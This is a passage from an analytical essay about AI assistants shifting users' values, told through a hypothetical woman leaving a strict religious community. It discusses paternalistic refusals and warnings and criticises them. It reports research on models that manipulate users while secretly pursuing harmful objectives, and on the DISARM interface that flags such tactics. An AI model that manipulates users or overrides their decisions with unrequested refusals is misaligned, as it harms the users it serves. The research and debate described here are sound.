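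Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach the model little about difficult cases. The angry email is arguably one of these easy examples. An example about someone like Ruth, who once asked for protection against her own later wishes, would be more useful.

Anthropic and OpenAI both admit that their models do not always behave as their published principles describe. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers, using AI models to judge how well each reply followed a developer's principles. When each company's own model did the judging, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on average against Anthropic's principles and GPT-4.1 scored 79% against OpenAI's, with lower scores on some important principles, such as avoiding political manipulation. A model may judge its own answers leniently. Both companies have since replaced these models and revised their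 documents.

### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, whose prohibitions have applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under certain conditions. A case against a company would have to show that:

- the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
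- it causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
- this causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A distorting effect is enough, so nobody has to prove that the company aimed to distort anyone's behaviour. People could still dispute whether the word "purposefully" covers techniques that a model learned in training without anyone intending it.

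A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, mention religious minorities as an example of a vulnerable group, so Ruth might qualify.

Article 5 could well apply if a companion app used her loneliness to talk her out of her savings, but it would be much harder to apply if an assistant gradually made her care less about her family. There may be no single decision to examine, and no agreement that the result was harmful. A court would also have to work out what she would have done otherwise, which raises the same problem of choosing a baseline as Kanwal and Tran's limit on influence.

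### Drift that the rules do not reach

Suppose that over 300 evenings Ruth's assistant puts her independence first in 200 answers and her family first in 100. Every answer is true and sensible, and nobody chose the proportion. The assistant has nothing to hide, so it passes Anthropic's disclosure test. It leaves every decision to Ruth, as OpenAI wants. It uses no manipulative technique, so Article 5 does not apply. A reviewer could find the pattern only by comparing months of conversations, and would then have to say what the right proportion was.

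Drift can also come through other people. Ruth's flatmates may be changing her more than the assistant is, and no rule requires the assistant to mention it. At most, Claude might ask about it because of Anthropic's general concern for users' wellbeing. The flatmates may also have picked up some of their phrases and opinions from AI systems, in conversations that Ruth's assistant never sees.

The same goes for a loss of variety across society. Anthropic wants Claude to remember that it talks to many people, so small nudges could add up, but a model in one conversation has no access to what it is saying in the others.

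### Exposing manipulation during a chat

Because rules for models don't protect users when a model breaks them, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface called DISARM that helps users recognise manipulation as it happens. It labels manipulative replies and highlights the wording responsible. It also explains how the tactic could influence the reader and what hidden incentive it might serve, and keeps a summary of the whole conversation. The researchers worked from a list of 17 tactics, such as flattery and appeals to authority, which they grouped into emotional, cognitive and social pressure.

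An early version had a panel beside the chat that listed every tactic detected so far. In interviews with 12 people who tried it, participants found the panel overwhelming and rarely used it. They paid more attention to short tags under individual messages. One participant had already sensed that the chatbot "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how", and learned from the tags what the tactic was called.

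In the main experiment, 488 people sought advice from a model that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. The beliefs of those who used the DISARM interface moved 78% less towards that objective than the beliefs of those without it.

This is a much better result than labels achieved with flattering chatbots, where they changed people's opinion of the chatbot but not its influence on them. Perhaps it helps to see exactly which words are influencing you. The cases also differ in that DISARM's users learned the model was working against them, which is a good reason to resist everything it recommends.

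Users of DISARM also thought the advice was more biased and less actionable. Distrust was appropriate here, but the experiment compared a manipulative model with and without warnings, so it does not show how people would treat an honest model flagged by mistake. If Ruth's assistant correctly told her that she had only until Friday to claim a benefit, and the interface flagged this as artificial urgency, she might ignore the deadline and lose the money.

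The experiment measured beliefs after a conversation, so it did not test whether values changed over a year. DISARM is also designed to find tactics and hidden incentives, so it might not flag an assistant that sincerely put independence first on 200 evenings out of 300.

### Prompts for noticing gradual change

*Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) looks for ways to help people notice slow changes in themselves. It deals mainly with changes in what people believe, how confident they are and what they count as evidence, and with the changes in behaviour that follow. An assistant that always replies fluently and agreeably can make a user more confident without giving her better reasons to be.

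They suggest four points at which simple habits could help. Ruth could use them like this:

- **Before a conversation**, she decides whether she wants a tool, an adviser or a friend.
- **During it**, she asks for the strongest argument against the answer she has just received.
- **Over many conversations**, she watches for signs that her questions are narrowing. If she keeps rewording the same question, she stops and asks for alternatives.
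- **Before acting**, she checks with at least one independent source, and waits a while if the decision is important.

These are proposals for researchers to test. The last habit looks the most promising for Ruth because it doesn't depend on her noticing that her judgment has slipped. She can decide in advance to call her sister before any big decision. The third habit is harder, since people who are drifting usually feel that they are thinking normally.

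Even with a reliable alarm for drift, Ruth would not know whether to worry. Someone leaving a strict community ought to be changing quickly, so the alarm would go off every week. She would still have to ask whether she could give a reason for each change and listen to someone who disagreed with it.

### Whether any answer is neutral

Critics will say that no assistant can protect people's values impartially. If Ruth asks whether it is wrong to stop praying, the assistant might reply that only she can decide. Even this neutral-sounding reply takes a side, because it treats prayer as a personal choice, and her elders deny that it is one. Saying that stopping is wrong or harmless would take a side more openly, and refusing to discuss the question would leave her with whatever the last person told her.

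The critics are right, but some partial answers are fairer than others. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI's models should approach questions objectively but can take a side when a user asks. Ruth could ask for the best case a thoughtful believer would make for prayer, then for the best case from someone who gave it up. Neither answer would be neutral, but she would know which side each one took.

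Developers can also reverse the case and imagine a secular woman of Ruth's age who is joining the community and consults the same assistant. If the assistant keeps asking this woman whether she is sure but congratulates Ruth on her courage, it favours one direction of change. This mistake is easy to make because people tend to see changes they approve of as expressions of a person's true self.

The five candidates are not neutral either. Protecting reflection favours a life in which people question what they inherit, and an elder who considers obedience a virtue can reasonably object. The best reply is that Ruth asked the question. A member who would rather leave such matters to the elders can do so, and the assistant should help her write to them if she wants. But an assistant that answers Ruth honestly is still taking her side against people who think she should not have asked.

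### When protection becomes paternalism

If an assistant refuses to improve Ruth's letter because it thinks this is for her own good, it takes over a decision that belongs to her. It can leave the decision to her by warning that she may regret the letter and then improving it. But warnings also become overbearing if they come every evening. DISARM's design is a reasonable compromise, in which users see one notice they cannot avoid and can open further explanations if they want them.

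Suppose Ruth tells the assistant to stop suggesting that she talk to other people. Maya might have said the same to her companion program. The assistant should usually comply, because Ruth may have good reasons and knows where to find people. It could raise the matter once more if she were about to break with her sister, who may be the only person left who argues with her.

It would also be a mistake to give Ruth more warnings than other users just because of where she grew up. Khader's objection to some relational theories applies here. People who have had few options do not need more supervision when they get more.

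### When the pressures are oppressive

Some of the people Ruth still hears from want to frighten her into coming back. If an assistant protects her ties to them, it may be protecting the pressure she is trying to escape. It should protect her ability to reach other people, which does not require letting everyone reach her. She can keep her sister's number and block the elder who phones to tell her that she is damned. If her father has threatened her, her safety matters more than preserving the option to return home.

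Variety needs a similar qualification, because a strict community makes a society more varied while allowing little dissent among its own members. Protecting both kinds of variety means leaving the community free to live by its rules and helping members who question those rules to find each other. An assistant should not help the leaders identify the doubters, even if doing so might help the community last longer.

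People outside the community also exert pressure. Ruth's flatmates may laugh at prayer, and she may stop mentioning it for the same reason she used to hide her doubts. An assistant that noticed only the community's pressure would miss this.

The assistant usually hears only Ruth's side, and what she says about her mother after a quarrel may be unfair, so it cannot tell from this whether the family is controlling or merely upset. It can ask her what happened the last time she said no to them, and whether they would still see her if she said it again.
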